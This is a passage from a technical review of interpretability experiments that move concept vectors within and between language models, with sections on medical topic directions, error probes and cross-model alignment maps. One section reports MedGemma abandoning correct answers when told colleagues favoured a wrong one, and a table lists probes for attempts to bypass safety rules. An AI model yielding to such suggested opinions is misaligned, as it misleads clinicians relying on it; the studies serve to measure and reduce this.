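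The other dimensions may also matter more than the table suggests. In another experiment, Tang and colleagues added examples to a prompt that had none and transplanted only the resulting change in the hidden state. With 12 examples, transplanting the part of this change outside the subspace gave 58% accuracy, not far below the 66% from the part inside.

### Moving an operation from numbers to letters

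Shan (2026), in *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer*, designed a transplant in which copying the donor's answer would not help. One set of prompts asks Qwen 2.5 7B for the number before or after a given number from 0 to 15. Another set asks the same about the letters a to p. For each number $x$, Shan subtracted the hidden state for "after" from the one for "before" and added the difference to the state of a letter five places further along:

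$$h_{\text{letter}}(\text{after},\, x+5) \;+\; \big[h_{\text{number}}(\text{before},\, x) - h_{\text{number}}(\text{after},\, x)\big]$$

For $x = 3$, the recipient letter is i, counting a as 0. Without the edit, the right answer is j. If the edit transfers the operation, the answer should change to h, whereas c would match the donor's own answer, 2.

The score compares the log probabilities of the two candidate answers, here h and j. It is 0 if the edit has no effect and 1 if it moves the comparison as far as asking for the previous letter would. At layers 20 and 21, the score averaged 0.554 over transfers from numbers to letters and from letters to numbers. Random vectors of the same length scored about 0.03. Four dummy patches had no effect, as expected.

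Shan's prompts also included a third operation, which mirrors the sequence, so 0 becomes 15 and 1 becomes 14. Vectors for a different change between the three operations scored 0.287, so only about half of the effect was specific to the change from "after" to "before". For example, a vector for the change from "after" to "mirror" could score well just by making j less likely. The operation-specific part was 0.375 in one direction between the two domains and 0.159 in the other.

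Shan chose 36 combinations of domains, operations and wordings in advance, and only this one passed on two separate data sets. Most of the others never reached the transplant stage because the model made too many errors on the plain task. Five combinations passed on the first data set, but two of them did not qualify for retesting on the second, and two more failed there.

### Donors from other kinds of task

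In *Hidden APIs in Language Models*, Ma, Luo and colleagues (2026) tried to move a compact description of a situation that the recipient could use for several purposes. Their prompts described a small network of relations, the contents of a program's memory, or the premises of a proof. They saved the hidden state before choosing the next instruction, such as to copy a value or check a conclusion. They trained an encoder to compress this state into a code that preserved the model's responses to many instructions. In Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3 8B, one code shared by all the instructions described those responses more compactly than separate codes did.

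In the transplant test, the code from a donor prompt was inserted into a recipient prompt. The intended change happened in 91% of cases, and 88% of the items that should have stayed the same did. Irrelevant details of the donor leaked into the recipient at a rate of 15%.

They compared donors by averaging these three scores. Donors from the same family of tasks scored 0.88, donors from another family 0.78, and random donors matched for the size of the edit 0.53. The donor and recipient were always the same model. Like the average of Cause and Iso, this average makes weak interventions look better than they are, since a patch that did nothing would score 0.67. Random donors did worse than no patch, and donors from another family did only somewhat better than no patch. The averages therefore don't show whether a code from a proof can change a program's memory in the intended way.

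### Steering one emotion changes its neighbours

In *Stories in Space*, Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues (2026) measured how much steering a model towards one concept affects others. They had Llama 3.1 8B read short stories and, after each sentence, rate from 0 to 10 how happy, sad, angry, surprising, frightening or disgusting the story was. They then steered the model towards one emotion at a time and recorded all six ratings. They did the same with six genres.

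Steering towards sadness also raised the ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The researchers could predict such side effects from a map of the concepts built from the model's unsteered ratings. The distance between two concepts on the map correlated with the effect of steering one on the rating of the other (0.65 for emotions and 0.42 for genres). The emotions formed two main clusters, one with happiness and surprise and one with the other four. Steering towards an emotion in one cluster had an average effect close to zero on the other cluster, although increases and decreases could have cancelled out.

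Part of this spread may be correct behaviour. Sadness and anger often share causes in stories, so a reader who began to see a story as sadder might reasonably see it as angrier too. The distances between emotions on the model's map correlated at 0.93 with distances based on human ratings of emotion words. A more precise vector might therefore not remove the side effects.

But the vectors may have been imprecise. Bigelow and colleagues used probe weights and differences of means, and corrected neither for the other emotions. Differences of means had weaker side effects than probe weights, but also a smaller maximum effect on the target emotion. Probe weights had no effect when added at a single layer, because later layers compensated, and worked only when the researchers added them across seven layers. So the experiment shows that ordinary steering also changes related concepts, but not that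 every possible edit must.

### Controls that a claim of isolation needs

The first control is a random edit of the same length as the real one. Matching only the number of dimensions isn't enough, because a random 73-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional state contains on average 1.8% of the squared length of the difference between donor and recipient. Swapping inside it changes the state only about 13% as much as swapping the whole state, and the learned subspace probably contains much more of the difference. Tang and colleagues partly addressed this by adding noise of equal length inside and outside their subspace, and the noise inside did far more damage. Shan matched the length of every random vector to that of the real edit.

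Random edits are a weak comparison, though, because most directions have little effect on later layers. A component from an unrelated task, or from a different change of operation, is a harder test because, like the real component, it comes from the model's own hidden states. In Shan's experiment, such a component scored about half as high as the real one. When the subspace stays fixed, an unrelated donor similarly shows whether the donor's content matters or whether any realistic content would have the same effect.

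Experimenters also need to measure behaviour that should not change, especially behaviour related to the target. If they steer a model towards sadness, for example, an arithmetic test would miss any effect on anger. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares directions at strengths that change the model's predictions on neutral text by the same amount, so a direction doesn't look better merely because its edit was larger. It notes that edits matched in this way can still disrupt a specific task to different degrees.

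Finally, the donor's answer should be wrong for the recipient. In a medical test, the donor case might call for atropine and the recipient case for a different drug. If the recipient model chooses atropine after the transplant, the transplant copied the donor's answer instead of the procedure for reaching it.

### What the cleanly moved concepts have in common

Output format and output language could be moved with the least effect on other concepts. Both are choices among a few options, and a model can express nearly any fact in either format and name nearly any object in either language. Park and colleagues would call such concepts causally separable. Sadness and anger are also distinct, but they tend to occur together and for similar reasons.

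The model also uses these choices at a particular point. It settles the format with the first token of the answer, and in translation, information about the language reaches the last token several layers before information about the meaning. An experimenter can therefore target one choice by its position or layer, without having to separate directions in the hidden states. Emotions in a story depend on many sentences, so there is no obvious place to change one without changing the others.

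Most of the successful transplants also used donor and recipient prompts with almost the same layout, which reduces the problem that the best direction varies with context. The definitions experiment is an exception because hidden states from translation prompts also worked in prompts that asked for a definition, but it transferred only a single familiar word.

Some concepts seem easier to change in isolation partly because researchers checked for fewer side effects. In the translation experiments, researchers tracked only a word's meaning and its language, while Bigelow and colleagues measured five emotions besides the one they targeted. Measuring formality or cultural associations might show that transplanting a language changes those too.

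A clinical procedure has few of the features that made the other transplants easy. It extends over many tokens, almost never occurs without medical content, and is closely related to medical knowledge and general problem solving. In these experiments, the transplant most like a procedure was the change from "next" to "previous", and about half of its effect was not specific to that operation.

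## Is medical content encoded separately from the rest?

Topic is the easiest of the four senses of medical reasoning to study because hospitals already label their texts by subject. When a patient goes home, a coder reads the notes and records the diagnosis as a code from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD). The codes are grouped into broad chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system. In *Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs*, Vaidyanathan, Nagar and colleagues (2026) used these codes to look for a direction for each chapter in 11 Qwen and Gemma models with 4 to 30 billion parameters.

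### Organ systems in hospital notes

They collected 8,617 discharge notes and labelled each with the chapter of its main diagnosis, out of 17. For each note, they averaged the hidden states of all its tokens and encoded the result with an SAE. The direction for chapter $C$ is the difference between the average SAE entries of notes inside and outside the chapter, converted back into hidden-state coordinates:

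$$v_C = W_{\text{dec}}\,\big(\bar f_{C} - \bar f_{\text{not } C}\big)$$

A hidden state is the sum of the SAE's reconstruction and its reconstruction error, so the ordinary difference of means equals $v_C$ plus the difference in mean error.

The chapters were easy to detect. The best single SAE entry for a chapter had an average AUROC of 0.80 to 0.92 in the Qwen models and 0.70 to 0.90 in the Gemma models, measured on notes that were not used to choose it. Probes using the whole hidden state reached 0.90 to 0.93 in 10 of the 11 models. Detection worked almost equally well at every depth.

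The notes include a section that states the discharge diagnosis, so an entry might respond only to the name of a disease. To check this, Vaidyanathan and colleagues took the ten best entries for each chapter and counted how many became active on other texts. A bare diagnosis such as "acute myocardial infarction" activated two or three of the ten in the Qwen models, but this comparison is weak because a few words may give an entry fewer chances to become active than a long note does. Notes from the neighbouring chapter, a better comparison, activated only 0.3 to 0.6 of the ten on average.

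The matching figure for a chapter's own notes is ten out of ten, but the researchers defined it that way. An entry active on every note of its own chapter and on only 3 to 6% of other notes would have an AUROC of at least 0.94, higher than they measured. The entries must therefore be inactive on some of their own chapter's notes or active on notes from chapters other than the neighbouring one.

Correlations between concepts limit how well even an ideal direction can isolate a chapter. Only women have notes in the pregnancy chapter, for example, so any direction that detects the chapter also carries information about the patient's sex.

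To test whether the models use these directions, Vaidyanathan and colleagues asked the models to choose a note's chapter from 17 lettered options. They added the correct chapter's vector to the hidden state of the last token, choosing the layer and strength on half of the notes and measuring the effect on the other half. In four of the five Qwen models, the probability of the correct letter rose by 0.04 to 0.07, from starting values between 0.38 and 0.58. Random vectors of the same length did not produce this gain. The effect was much smaller in the six Gemma models, at most 0.02, and in two of them the chapter vector did no better than random vectors.

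In the Qwen models, the vectors worked best at 60 to 85% of the depth, although the chapter could be read at almost every depth. The choice of vector also mattered. In one comparison on Qwen3 8B, $v_C$ raised the probability by up to 0.038, while the ordinary difference of means never raised it by more than 0.003. The part that the SAE misses seems to have hurt more than it helped.

The starting values may understate what the models have learned, because the published prompt pairs 11 of the 17 chapter names with the wrong code ranges. For example, codes 390 to 459 are circulatory diseases in the ICD's ninth revision, but the prompt assigns them to the sense organs.

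Each vector works as a hint, because the experimenters chose it by looking up the right answer, so these gains don't show that the models became better at diagnosis. When the experimenters kept the vector switched on while three models wrote free-text diagnoses, 1.1 to 2.3 more notes per hundred received a diagnosis from the correct chapter, and a vector for the wrong chapter made the results worse. Such a hint could be realistic, since a hospital often knows which department a patient is in, but a prompt can also provide it. Telling a model that it was a specialist in the right field raised accuracy on the multiple-choice task by 2.9 to 11.2 points.

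The fifth Qwen model, II-Medical-8B, had extra medical training but gave the same letter for about 98% of the notes. It was right 6.2% of the time, compared with 5.9% for guessing. Yet its hidden states just before the answer separated the chapters more clearly than those of any other model, and adding the chapter vector raised the probability of the correct letter from 0.062 to 0.135. A developer who saw only its answers might try to transplant medical content that the model already had but failed to use.

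One experiment tested whether answers with a stronger topic signal were also better. Qwen3.5 27B answered orthopaedic questions under different prompts, and two clinical raters compared the answers without knowing which prompt had produced them. They preferred the answer with the stronger musculoskeletal signal in 55.7% of 194 comparisons, which is not reliably better than chance. In the quarter of comparisons with the largest difference in signal, they preferred it 76% of the time. A very weak signal may mean that an answer is off topic, but an answer can be on topic and still be wrong.

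### Which layers matter for medical knowledge

Stored knowledge is harder to isolate because it consists of a great many separate facts. Marinescu, Gruber and Fajardo (2025), in *Medical Interpretability and Knowledge Maps of Large Language Models*, looked for the layers that matter for different kinds of medical fact. They applied four methods to five models:

- They used UMAP, a nonlinear method for drawing high-dimensional data in fewer dimensions, and measured how well the hidden states clustered by label.
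- They measured how strongly small changes to each layer's weights would affect the model's loss.
- They removed one layer at a time and had another model rate the damage to the answer.
- They patched the output of a layer from one prompt into another.

The table shows the layers that these methods pointed to in Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80.

| Kind of knowledge | Layers |
|---|---|
| Patient's age | 0–5 |
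| Symptoms | 0–9 and 15–40 |
| Diseases | 0–5, possibly 27–37 |
| Drugs | 15–45 |
| Drug doses | 0–40, inconclusive |

The ranges overlap heavily, and the methods often disagree about them. The researchers' criteria would also always select some layers. For three of the methods, they chose the layers that scored in the top quarter for that method, and there would be a top quarter even if every layer mattered almost equally. For UMAP, they chose the layers where clustering improved fastest. The map also covers only medical subjects, so it cannot show whether layers 15 to 45 matter more for drugs than for law or cooking. Knowing the layers would help an engineer decide where to look for a component, but a layer that matters for drugs may also hold everything else.

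The clusters themselves say more about how the models organise knowledge. To score them, Marinescu and colleagues compared $a$, a hidden state's average distance to others with the same label, with $b$, its average distance to the nearest group with a different label:

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups. In most of the models, drugs clustered better by medical specialty than by how they work in the body. This matters for the tractor case, where choosing atropine depends on how it works. A component found by clustering drugs might mostly encode which specialty prescribes them, which is closer to topic than to the knowledge the case requires.

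Some of this knowledge may not lie along a straight line either. In Llama's hidden states, patients' ages followed a curve with a gap between 17 and 18. Descriptions of late-stage Parkinson's disease were sometimes closer to descriptions of good health than descriptions of earlier stages were. The researchers measured these shapes after applying UMAP, which can bend and tear data, so UMAP may have caused some of the curvature. If the curvature is real, transplanting a patient's age or stage of disease would require a subspace, as it did for the weekdays.

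### Medical information when the model answers

Even if medical content has its own directions, a model may use them at some tokens and not at others. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, studied this by giving models 60 descriptions of symptoms and asking how urgently each patient needed care, on four levels from staying at home to going to an emergency department. Gemma 3 4B was right in 55.0% of cases when it answered with a letter and 71.7% when it answered in its own words. The larger Gemma 3 12B was right in 81.7% of cases with letters and 71.7% in its own words.

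For each model, the researchers selected three SAE entries that responded to medical text and rarely to other text. These entries nearly always peaked within the patient description. In both Gemma models and in Qwen3 8B, all three were inactive at the last token before the letter in all 60 cases.

But Gemma 3 12B usually chose an acceptable letter, and a model computes the letter from the hidden state of that last token. The clinical information must therefore have reached the token in a form that those three entries don't detect, so the researchers trained probes on all the SAE entries to tell whether a case was an emergency.

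| Model | AUROC in the description | AUROC at the last token before the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.954 | 0.871 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.993 | 0.836 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.999 | 0.525 |

Urgency was still readable at the last token in the Gemma models but not in Qwen. However, the Qwen SAE fails to reconstruct about 34% of the hidden state, so the urgency may be encoded in the part it misses.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues also used a natural-language autoencoder, a model trained to describe hidden states in words, on Gemma 3 12B. Its output was always mainly about medicine for hidden states in the patient description, and always mainly about the multiple-choice format at the last token, with medicine secondary. In both Gemma models, over 91% of the direct effect on the answer letters' scores came from entries that peaked on the text of the answer options, and none came from the three medical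 entries. This measures only direct effects, and medical entries at earlier tokens can still influence the answer through attention.

These results seem to conflict with the success of the chapter vectors, which researchers added at the last token. But a chapter vector combines many SAE entries and distinguishes one part of medicine from another, while the three medical entries distinguish medicine from everything else. When the model chooses a letter, it needs to represent which option fits, but no longer that the text is medical. Copying the "medical" component from a donor's last token might therefore transfer nothing, even though that component is strong a few dozen tokens earlier.

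### Does a wrong answer look the same in every subject?

If models had a general problem-solving component, failures of reasoning might leave a similar trace in every subject. *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (Vaddi and Vaddi, 2026) tested a related idea with neurons, the individual units inside each layer. Earlier work had found that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons could be used to predict whether it would give a false answer to a general-knowledge question. Vaddi and Vaddi trained such predictors in five models on six kinds of task, including law, finance, science and code, and tested each predictor on all six.

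The average AUROC was 0.783 on the task used for training and 0.563 on the others. None of the tasks was medical, so this is only indirect evidence, but it suggests a detector trained on general questions may work poorly on clinical ones.

This is weaker evidence that each subject has its own neurons for errors. The tasks differed in much more than subject. One was to identify the sentiment of financial news, and another was to find security flaws in code. The method for selecting neurons was also unstable. When Vaddi and Vaddi retrained a predictor on the same task with a different random seed, the overlap between the two sets of neurons averaged only 0.47, where 1 means identical sets. As with the truth probes described earlier, poor transfer also does not rule out a shared component.

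### Errors on questions the model can usually answer

*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) reports the experiment that most directly addresses medical reasoning. Liu had Llama 3.1 8B answer 10,178 medical exam questions ten times each, writing out its reasoning with some randomness in the choice of words. Liu classed a wrong answer as "overthinking" if it was longer than 200 tokens and at least six of the ten answers to that question were right. Over 99% of wrong answers were that long, so in practice the label means an occasional mistake on a question that the model usually gets right. Overthinking accounted for 31% of the wrong answers. Another language model sorted most of the rest into errors of fact and errors of logic.

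A linear probe on the last token of the finished answer distinguished overthinking from the other errors with 71.6% accuracy. Always guessing "other" would have given 66.7%. The probe correctly classified 90% of the other errors but only 34% of the overthinking ones, so its balanced accuracy, the average of the two rates, was 62%. This is a weak signal, but above the 50% expected by chance. Probing before the model began its answer gave a balanced accuracy of 54.4%, so most of the signal appears while the model is writing.

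Liu argues that this signal is entangled with the computation that produces the answers. The main geometric evidence is a new measure, the specificity ratio. For each kind of error $m$, take the difference between the average hidden state of correct answers and that of the errors, and scale it to a unit vector $v_m$. Average the three vectors to get a shared direction $\bar v$. The ratio is the share of $v_m$'s squared length that lies outside that direction:

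$$s_m = \frac{\|v_m - \mathrm{proj}_{\bar v}\, v_m\|^2}{\|v_m\|^2}$$

For overthinking it was 0.119, so about 88% of the vector lay along the shared direction.

The ratio says less than it seems to. If any two of the three vectors have the same cosine $c$, the formula reduces to

$$s = \tfrac{2}{3}(1 - c)$$

The average cosine in Liu's data was 0.820, which gives a ratio of 0.12. The ratio is therefore just another measure of how similar the three kinds of error are. Some similarity is inevitable, because all three vectors start from the same average of correct answers. When Liu shuffled the error labels, the ratio averaged 0.370, so the real errors overlap more than arbitrary groups of errors would. But the formula doesn't measure how the model works out an answer, and what the errors share could be something like low confidence.

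Liu compares the result with refusal, the model's tendency to decline harmful requests. The same steering code could change refusal, and the refusal direction had a ratio of 0.999. However, the average did not include the refusal vector, and almost any unrelated direction would score about as high. A random direction in 4,096 dimensions has an expected ratio of 0.9998 but is usually useless for steering, so a high ratio doesn't show that a direction will work.

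A low ratio also doesn't rule out separation. A ratio of 0.119 corresponds to an angle of about 20 degrees between the overthinking vector and the shared direction. By the formula given earlier, ignoring the shared part would make a reading 2.9 times as noisy. That is a serious problem for such a weak signal, but it doesn't make the reading impossible.

### What happened when Liu edited the hidden states

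Liu then tried to correct errors on 1,273 new questions, which Llama answered with about 65 to 67% accuracy, depending on the run. The table shows some of the edits.

| Edit | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Add the vector for the likeliest kind of error, at one layer | −0.2 |
| Add such vectors at five layers | −1.6 |
| Add the weights of the overthinking probe | +1.5 |
| Add the same weights at double strength | −3.8 |
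| Add the shared direction | −12.1 |
| Delete the overthinking direction | −3.6 |
| Delete a random direction (average of ten, on 300 questions) | +0.3 |
| Apply a trained nonlinear edit | +2.8 |

None of the 29 versions of linear steering reliably improved accuracy. The edits were strong enough to change 38 to 56% of the answers, but they corrected about as many as they made wrong, or fewer. Similar edits failed in Qwen 2.5 7B and on science and engineering questions.

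This failure could occur even without entanglement. In the tractor case, the right answer depends on the narrow pupils and on what atropine does, and a vector averaged over thousands of correct answers to other questions contains neither fact. Adding it could make the hidden state more like one that follows a correct answer, but it could not supply the missing step. Even if correctness had its own direction, perpendicular to every other concept's, moving along it would not identify the right option.

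The test also included few overthinking errors to correct. Liu defined these errors using answers generated with a lot of randomness but tested most of the edits with very little, and at that setting the model got most of the overthinking questions right. Steering still didn't help in a smaller test with the original amount of randomness, where it lowered accuracy by 6.7 points.

Deleting the overthinking direction gives stronger evidence of overlap. It turned 177 correct answers into wrong ones and only 131 wrong answers into correct ones, whereas deleting random directions did no damage on average. Liu refers to this edit as LEACE, but a footnote says that the full LEACE formula remains untested. The edit was a plain projection, with $\hat d$ the unit vector between the two averages:

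$$h' = h - \hat d\,(\hat d \cdot h)$$

This edit uses one vector both to measure the concept and to change it. In the earlier two-dimensional example, the same edit applied to medicine would set the medical value to $-0.6b$ instead of zero, so the error depends on the reasoning value $b$. Some of the lost accuracy could therefore come from the method. A variant that partly corrects for correlations lost only 2.1 points, which is not statistically distinguishable from no loss. As in the steering experiments, random directions are a weak control. Deleting the direction of an unrelated concept would be a fairer test.

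Liu acknowledges that the result could also mean the model needs this direction to reason correctly. In that case, the direction would be part of the reasoning itself, and the damage would not show whether reasoning is separable from other things.

The trained nonlinear edit is a further reason not to infer that separation is impossible. Liu trained a small network to compute a different correction for each hidden state, aiming to move overthinking states towards the average of correct ones. It fixed 140 answers and broke 104. The gain is modest and comes from one experiment, but it indicates that an edit that depends on the state can do some of what fixed vectors could not.

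Adding or deleting one fixed direction therefore did not repair these errors in this experiment. Whether medical reasoning can be separated from anything else remains open, because Liu never tried to find a direction for reasoning, and the labels mark only wrong answers. The signal is also not specifically medical. A probe trained on the medical questions could tell overthinking errors from correct answers in science and engineering with 61.4% balanced accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing.

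Reading the signal was still useful. Liu trained a probe to predict whether a finished answer was correct and let the model withhold the answers that scored lowest. On the 60% of test questions that it still answered, accuracy was 5.5 points higher, at 72.3%. The probe had an AUROC of 0.610, compared with 0.569 for the best measure based on the model's own output probabilities. Taking the most common of ten answers gave 72.7% accuracy on all the questions but took ten times as much computation. Deciding when to abstain requires only a direction that correlates with errors, whatever else that direction encodes.

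### Answers swayed by a colleague's opinion

A clinician also needs to keep a correct conclusion when someone suggests a wrong one. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz (2026), in *Probing Bias Formation in Medical LLMs through Activation Steering*, gave MedGemma 27B, a medical model from Google, 1,273 exam questions with and without a sentence saying that most colleagues favoured a particular wrong answer. Adding the sentence changed 135 correct answers to the suggested wrong one.

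The researchers first suppressed the SAE entries that differed most between the two versions, but this restored none of the correct answers. They then compared layers and found that the overall direction of the difference stayed much the same from layer 26 to layer 35, while the entries that made it up kept changing. Layers 26 and 27 shared only a third of their top entries. A direction can evidently be stable even when no small set of SAE entries represents it, so the bias might still have had a removable component even though suppressing the entries didn't work.

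Subtracting the average difference at layer 29 restored 21.9% of the swayed answers. Using separate vectors for different groups of questions raised this to 29.2%. On questions without the misleading sentence, the single vector made the model lose 8.8% of its correct answers. Since the sentence had swayed 10.6% of all answers, the vector would restore about 2.3% of the total, so leaving it on all the time would probably do more harm than good.

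The vector may also represent something other than the model's tendency to adopt a colleague's opinion. Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz compared prompts with and without the sentence giving that opinion, so the difference also reflects the sentence's presence. Comparing cases where the sentence swayed the answer with cases where it didn't would isolate the tendency better. They also used all 135 swayed answers to compute the vector, which left none for testing it.

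### Which senses have a component so far

The evidence for separate encoding is strongest for topic. Researchers can tell from a model's hidden states which organ systems a new note concerns, and in the Qwen models they can shift an answer towards a chosen organ system. Nobody has yet checked whether the shift leaves the patient's age or the severity of the illness unchanged, so the evidence for isolation is incomplete even for topic.

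These studies trace stored medical knowledge to ranges of layers, but they don't identify a component that holds one medical fact separately from related facts. A test like the one for cities could change the usual dose a model gives for a drug, then check that the model still correctly states what the drug treats.

None of this work has found a component for clinical procedure, mainly because nobody has looked for one with suitable comparisons. Liu compared right answers with wrong ones, while Ayadi and Hautli-Janisz compared prompts with and without a hint. Neither comparison separates working through a case from recalling a fact. There is slightly more evidence for a general problem-solving component, since the overthinking signal partly carries over from medicine to science. But so far researchers have only read that signal, and a signal that reveals an error doesn't necessarily contain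 the skill needed to avoid it.

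## Can a concept vector be moved from one model to another?

Almost all the transplants described so far used the same model as donor and recipient. Moving a concept vector into a different model also requires an alignment map, because the two models may use different coordinate systems.

### Fitting an alignment map

Researchers run both models on the same texts and save one hidden state per text from each. Models split text into tokens differently, so the saved state is usually that of the last token or a summary of all the tokens. If $h_A(x_i)$ and $h_B(x_i)$ are the two models' states for text $x_i$, the simplest map consists of the matrix $M$ and the constant $k$ that minimise

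$$\sum_i \|M\,h_A(x_i) + k - h_B(x_i)\|^2 + \lambda\,\|M\|^2$$

With $\lambda = 0$ this is ordinary least squares. A positive $\lambda$ gives ridge regression, which penalises large entries in $M$. The penalty is useful because a map between two 4,096-dimensional spaces has nearly 17 million entries, enough to fit chance patterns in the sample.

A stricter method, orthogonal Procrustes, allows only rotations and reflections. Subtract each model's average state, put the remaining vectors in the rows of $X_A$ and $X_B$, and compute a singular value decomposition, which factors a matrix into a turn, a stretch and another turn:

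$$X_B^\top X_A = U S V^\top, \qquad R = U V^\top$$

The map $R$ keeps the rotation and drops the stretch $S$. It therefore can't correct for directions that the recipient uses more strongly than the donor does, but it has less freedom to fit noise.

The experimenter must also decide which layers to pair. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fix a layer of the smaller model and choose the layer of the larger one whose hidden states correlate best with those of the fixed layer. For Gemma 2, they pair layer 20 of the 2B model with layer 33 of the 9B model. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* pairs layers at about the same relative depth, such as layer 14 of 32 and layer 21 of 48.

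### Different rules for read and write directions

Suppose a concept changes the donor's hidden state from $h$ to $h + v$. The map sends these two states to $Mh + k$ and $Mh + Mv + k$. The constant $k$ cancels in the difference, so the corresponding change in the recipient is $Mv$. Multiplying a write direction by $M$ therefore transfers it to the recipient.

A read direction $w$ takes a dot product with a hidden state, so the recipient's state must first return to the donor's coordinates. If $N$ and $k'$ are the map fitted in the opposite direction, the reading is

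$$w \cdot (N h_B + k') = (N^\top w) \cdot h_B + w \cdot k'$$

The recipient's read direction is $N^\top w$, which uses the transpose of the reverse map.

In the earlier two-dimensional example, medicine and reasoning had the write directions $m = (1, 0)$ and $r = (0.6, 0.8)$, and $m^* = (1, -0.75)$ read medicine alone. Suppose a second model's hidden states are those of the first multiplied by

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -2 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

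The write directions become $Mm = (0, 1)$ and $Mr = (-1.6, 0.6)$. The transpose of the reverse map $M^{-1}$ turns $m^*$ into $(0.375, 1)$. The dot product of this vector with $Mm$ is 1, and with $Mr$ it is $-0.6 + 0.6 = 0$, so it still reads the medical value and is unaffected by reasoning.

If we mapped the read direction forward by mistake, we would get $Mm^* = (1.5, 1)$, whose dot products with the two write directions are 1 and $-1.8$. A text with a lot of reasoning would then seem strongly non-medical. An experimenter might conclude that the second model entangles the two concepts, even though the mistaken conversion caused the result.

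Any exact, invertible map preserves every reading, because

$$(M^{-\top} w) \cdot (M v) = w \cdot v$$

for all $w$ and $v$. The angles can change, in this example from 53 to 69 degrees, but any concepts that a linear method can separate in one model are also separable in the other. For a rotation, $M^{-\top}$ equals $M$, so both rules give the same vector.

The same rules apply to entire SAEs. Chen and colleagues moved one from a small model to a larger one by passing the encoder, which reads the hidden states, through the reverse map and the decoder directions through the forward map.

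### Approximate maps and unequal widths

Real alignment maps are never exact, and a map between models of different widths has no inverse. Gemma 2 9B has 3,584 dimensions and Gemma 2 2B has 2,304, so a linear map from the larger to the smaller loses at least 1,280 dimensions. The map can still preserve the concepts of interest if their write directions remain linearly independent after mapping. This would be impossible in the two-dimensional example, because a map into one dimension would put $m$ and $r$ on the same line. A linear map from 2B to 9B can keep everything the small model represents, but it can't produce anything that the large model writes outside a 2,304-dimensional subspace.

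An inaccurate map can also mix concepts that both models represent separately. If it sends $m$ to $Mm + 0.2\,Mr$, raising the medical value by 2 also raises the reasoning value by 0.4. So a failed transplant between models is weak evidence that the concepts are entangled, unless a vector computed in the recipient fails in the same way.

To measure how much their maps lose, Chen and colleagues ran one model up to the chosen layer, converted its hidden states, and let the other model finish the prediction. They also tested round trips, since they had trained the two maps together to roughly undo each other. The table shows how much higher the prediction loss was than the finishing model's normal loss.

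| Models | Small to large | Large to small | Small to large and back | Large to small and back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M and 160M | 27% | 17% | under 1% | 4.7% |
| GPT-2 small and medium | 11% | 9.1% | under 1% | 1.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B and 9B | 39% | 8.3% | under 1% | 13% |

The round trips show that a smaller space can hold most of what the large model needs at that layer. The one-way results are less encouraging for transplanting ability. Gemma 2 2B had a loss of 2.73 when its later layers ran on the 9B model's converted states, compared with 2.52 when they ran on its own. Those layers couldn't use any extra information the 9B model had computed well enough to make up for the conversion errors.

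Individual concepts can transfer much better or worse than the hidden state as a whole. Chen and colleagues moved steering vectors meant to set the language of the reply from Gemma 2 2B to 9B. For some languages, the moved vector worked about as well as one computed in the larger model, but for others it had almost no effect. An average over concepts would hide this difference.

### What models with the same behaviour must share

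So far the argument has assumed that a good linear map exists. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, prove that one must exist in an idealised case. Take two models of the same width that give identical scores to every possible next token on every text. Let $\gamma_A(x)$ and $\gamma_B(x)$ be their final hidden states, and $\Lambda_A$ and $\Lambda_B$ the matrices that turn these states into scores, so that

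$$\Lambda_B\,\gamma_B(x) = \Lambda_A\,\gamma_A(x)$$

If $\Lambda_B$ has full rank, multiplying by its pseudoinverse gives

$$\gamma_B(x) = \Lambda_B^{+}\Lambda_A\,\gamma_A(x)$$

The matrix $\Lambda_B^{+}\Lambda_A$ is the same for every text, and it is invertible if $\Lambda_A$ has full rank and the hidden states span the whole space. Allowing constants in the final step adds at most a shift. Park and colleagues had shown that such a change of coordinates leaves predictions unchanged, and this theorem shows that the final states can differ in no other way. A linear method can therefore separate the same concepts in the final states of both models.

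No two separately trained models behave identically, but Lee and Kondor also prove an approximate version of their theorem, in which nearly equal scores imply nearly aligned states. This guarantee weakens if some directions in the hidden state barely affect the scores. The theorem doesn't cover middle layers, where most steering takes place and where two models could compute the same answer in different ways.

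Their second theorem applies more widely because it concerns only the part of the hidden state a given set of probes can detect. If the rows of $W$ are the probes, moving the state along a direction $v$ with $Wv = 0$ doesn't change their readings. Suppose the probes in two models produce the same family of readings on all texts. Then an invertible linear map connects the parts visible to the probes, even if the models have different widths and the rest of their hidden states have nothing in common. A developer who wants to move a few concepts doesn't need to align everything else. But the theorem assumes that both models represent these concepts, so it can't show that they do.

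Lee and Kondor trained 11 probes on Qwen 2.5 7B and moved them to Mistral 7B, using only unlabelled texts to align the models. The table shows the AUROC for five of the concepts.

| Concept | Qwen 2.5 7B | Moved to Mistral 7B | Moved to an untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.975 | 0.972 | 0.511 |
| Toxicity | 0.976 | 0.926 | 0.580 |
| Need for moderation | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.512 |
| Harmful content | 0.791 | 0.773 | 0.632 |
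| Attempts to bypass safety rules | 0.974 | 0.669 | 0.522 |

In another test they aligned only the part of the hidden states used by probes for eight concepts, not including privacy violation. A probe for privacy violations still reached 0.677 in Mistral, although hardly any of its direction lay in that part. Aligning the full hidden states gave 0.929. Lee and Kondor attribute this kind of leftover signal to correlations between concepts. A map built to carry only selected concepts can therefore carry traces of others, just as a subspace can within one model.

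### Steering with a smaller model's vectors

*CONTRANS* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced concept transplantation. The method takes a difference-of-means concept vector from a small donor model, converts it with a least-squares map, and adds the result to the hidden states of a larger model. In a first test, emotion vectors from LLaMA 7B made the 13B and 65B models name the chosen emotion when given scenarios that described a different one.

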